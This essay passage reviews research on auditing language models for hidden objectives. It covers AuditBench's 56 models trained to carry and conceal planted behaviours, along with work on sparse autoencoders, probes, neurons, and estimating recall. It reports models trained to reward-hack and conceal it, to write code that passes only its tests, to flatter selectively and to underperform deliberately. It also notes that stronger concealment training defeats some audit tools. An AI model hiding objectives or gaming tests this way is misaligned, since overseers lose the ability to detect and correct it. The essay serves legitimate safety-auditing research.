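Researchers can test an auditing tool by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking auditors to find the misbehavior without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four human teams found the objective.

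Wu and Che describe such audits as combining behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools, so we cannot tell from the three successes what the SAEs contributed. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning and needs no access to activations, was a good baseline in this audit. Marks concluded that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised.

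Three successes out of four is also weak evidence about the success rate, since the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams were looking for the same objective, so the result shows little about how often they would find a different one. The game is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects.

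The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 chats that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour, then used a system prompt to give the trained models the fictional model's name. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained the models to conceal it. The weaker form of this training used examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also penalised disclosures. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

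The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a second language model judged whether any of them matched it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
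| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are supplied, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second model wrote many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

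The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models given the stronger concealment training. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 investigations using chat alone, and in eight with an SAE. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so all these results may be somewhat optimistic.

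In another case, the SAE surfaced useful evidence but the agent did not use it. The planted behaviour was to write code that passed only the specific tests it would face. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor can therefore miss the misconduct even when the tool lists the right concept.

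AuditBench may understate what SAEs can do. Its SAE tool examined activations on 50 generic prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that depends on the subject or the user. It also used SAEs from Goodfire, which had removed many harmful features from the SAE that Jiang and colleagues used. A more capable agent might also make better use of noisy evidence.

Other tools for reading activations have done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. Auditing agents given this tool outperformed baselines when investigating a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which semantic search would have needed.

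Wu and Che's method always ranked the planted objective first in the two models they audited. On one of these, Mistral, they also tested an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, which learns shared features from a pair of models. Neither ranked the objective first. Comparing the model with others seems to have mattered more here than using sparse features.

Black-box methods can also fail. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

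### Detecting a concept that already has a name

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether SAEs help to detect a concept once someone has named it. It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For these tasks, it compares five kinds of ordinary classifier trained on a model's activations with probes that use the 16 or 128 SAE features that differ most between the two classes.

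For each of 113 tasks, the study selected the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When training data were plentiful, an SAE probe was selected on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit when examples were scarce or when one class was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons, an SAE probe also did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or when the new texts differed from the training texts.

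The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC cannot be converted directly into recall. Suppose 1,000 transcripts in a corpus of 1,000,000 are positive, and auditors can read the 20,000 with the highest scores. One classifier ranks 950 of the positives at the top and the other 50 at the bottom. A second ranks all 1,000 just below the top 5% of negatives. Both have an AUC of 0.95, but recall is 95% with the first and zero with the second.

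In a test closer to an auditor's problem, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They trained probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data.

Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on examples like their training data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

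Smith and colleagues said their team had given SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, but would keep SAEs as one tool among others. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained failures. In their own project, SAE features had revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, although they thought simpler methods could have found these too.

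### Convincing features and missing ones

An SAE that produces sensible-looking features may still have learned little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to random. The baselines scored about as well as the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and changing one fact in a model without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

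The most successful baseline was only partly random. It could learn when each feature should activate, and could turn each feature's direction by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. When the researchers kept the directions fixed, one type of SAE reconstructed 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related problem, that SAEs trained on language models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs trained on models with learned weights.

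The interpretability score is also a poor measure of how many instances a feature misses. Korznikov and colleagues tested each feature's description on 100 texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose a concept appears in one text in 1,000, and the feature activates on only half of those. The 50 random texts then have about a 2.5% chance of including any example the feature missed, so the feature can earn a nearly perfect score with 50% recall. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study made a similar mistake when they judged their searches by the documents they had retrieved.

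In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many each SAE learned. Some features were active in about one sample in 16, and others in as few as one in 316,000. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. The best design recovered 43%.

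Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. If the best design had learned exactly the most common 43%, it would have missed every feature that occurred in fewer than about one sample in 1,100. For the other designs, the cutoff would have been about one in 35. Real activations are not made this way, so these cutoffs do not apply directly to transcripts. Still, the experiment supports the worry that SAEs will leave out rare misconduct.

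### Does the distinction between known and unknown concepts explain the results?

Peng and colleagues distinguish between detecting named concepts and discovering new ones. Both probing studies tested detection, since they started from named concepts. Marks makes a stronger defence of SAEs, arguing that even an SAE that captured every concept perfectly might not produce better probes. A poor probe therefore doesn't prove that the SAE lacks the right concept.

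SAEs also did better in some discovery experiments. Movva and colleagues' SAE method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or selecting directly from text embeddings. Human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

But the distinction cannot explain all the negative results. The artificial-data experiment tested whether SAEs would find the right features without being given a concept to detect, and they missed most of the rare ones. AuditBench was also a discovery task, since the agent had to work out the hidden behaviour, and SAEs gave it little help. In the online discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, especially ones that don't need access to activations.

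The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Peng and colleagues make. SAEs can find patterns common enough to predict an outcome across a large dataset, but none of these studies showed that they can find a behaviour that occurs in a handful of transcripts out of a million.

People also disagree about how much discovery matters. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and puts more weight on overseeing a model's thinking when no labelled data can separate unwanted thinking from the rest. For example, a model may give a correct answer because the answer is correct or because it expects the user to believe it, and the text looks the same either way.

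### Reading neurons directly

Researchers adopted SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Several groups now dispute that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

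*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Goodfire researchers (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Earlier work at the nonprofit Transluce supports this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of this behaviour, so explaining it took about as few neurons as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured the output of a whole layer, after the model had mixed its neurons together.

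Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" when a text calls for the Gospel writer, and also when it calls for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic description of when that neuron activates did not mention "John", so an auditor searching the descriptions for that name would have missed the neuron.

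Shone and Dunlap (2026) test neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received additional training.

Neurons have two practical advantages for auditors. Auditors don't have to train a separate network to find them, so rare neurons can't be missed because of a reconstruction loss. The list of neurons also doesn't change between training runs, as an SAE's list of features does. But there may be too many active neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports tests of 23 open models in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token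 but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Even if 90% of neurons respond mainly to one concept, auditors cannot infer that the neurons have high recall. A neuron that activates only on deception may still be inactive during most deception.

### Using planted behaviour to estimate recall

Recall is easy to calculate for planted behaviour because auditors know how many instances exist. If they hide 14 instances in a corpus and the search finds all of them, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it finds at least 80% of instances like those. The Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule also needs 14 instances for this guarantee, but they must occur naturally. If one transcript in 1,000 is an instance, auditors would have to label about 14,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find 14.

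The shortcut is valid only if the search finds planted and natural instances equally often. AuditBench shows that a tool's success rate can differ widely between two kinds of instance, even when the behaviours are the same. The best tool, which had the model continue raw text, succeeded in about 85% of investigations when the models had learned the behaviours from documents. Its overall average of 58% implies that it succeeded in only about 31% when they had learned them from demonstrations. Developers who tested it only on the first group would have greatly overestimated its performance on the second.

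Suppose a transcript search had a gap of the same size, finding 85% of planted instances and 31% of natural ones, and reviewers confirmed 900 natural instances. Using the planted result, the auditors would estimate that the search had missed about 160 natural instances, when it had actually missed about 2,000.

Misconduct that develops during ordinary training may well be harder to find than planted misconduct. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it might be more diffuse, whereas narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. The agent in AuditBench also knew there was a behaviour to find and could make ten guesses. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and has to spend time on each false lead.

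The success rate of investigations also differs from the share of behaviours found. The 35.5% for ordinary chat could mean that each investigation has a 35.5% chance of finding any given behaviour. In that case, 16 independent investigations would almost certainly find all of them. It could also mean that the agent always finds about a third of the behaviours and never finds the rest, so further investigations would add nothing. The AuditBench results lie between these extremes. For example, the agent reliably noticed flattery, but rarely noticed when a model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally.

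None of these results gives an auditor a recall figure for searching a corpus of transcripts. AuditBench counts successful investigations of whole models, the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues reports AUC, and the artificial-data experiment counts features.

Auditors could measure recall using AuditBench's models, which have planted behaviours. They could give the models ordinary tasks, mix the transcripts into a real corpus and count how many instances of the behaviours a frozen search flags. Labellers would first have to read the models' transcripts to identify those instances, because a model with a hidden behaviour doesn't show it every time. The auditors should report recall separately for each behaviour and each way of planting it, since an average could hide a group that the search almost always misses. They should also compare the concept tool with keyword search, semantic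 search and a language model that reads each transcript, letting each method flag the same number of transcripts.

A random sample of the unflagged pool can then show whether the recall estimated from planted instances also holds for natural ones. In the example above, a sample of 12,900 from the 980,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about two missed instances if that estimate were right, and about 26 if the true recall were 31%.
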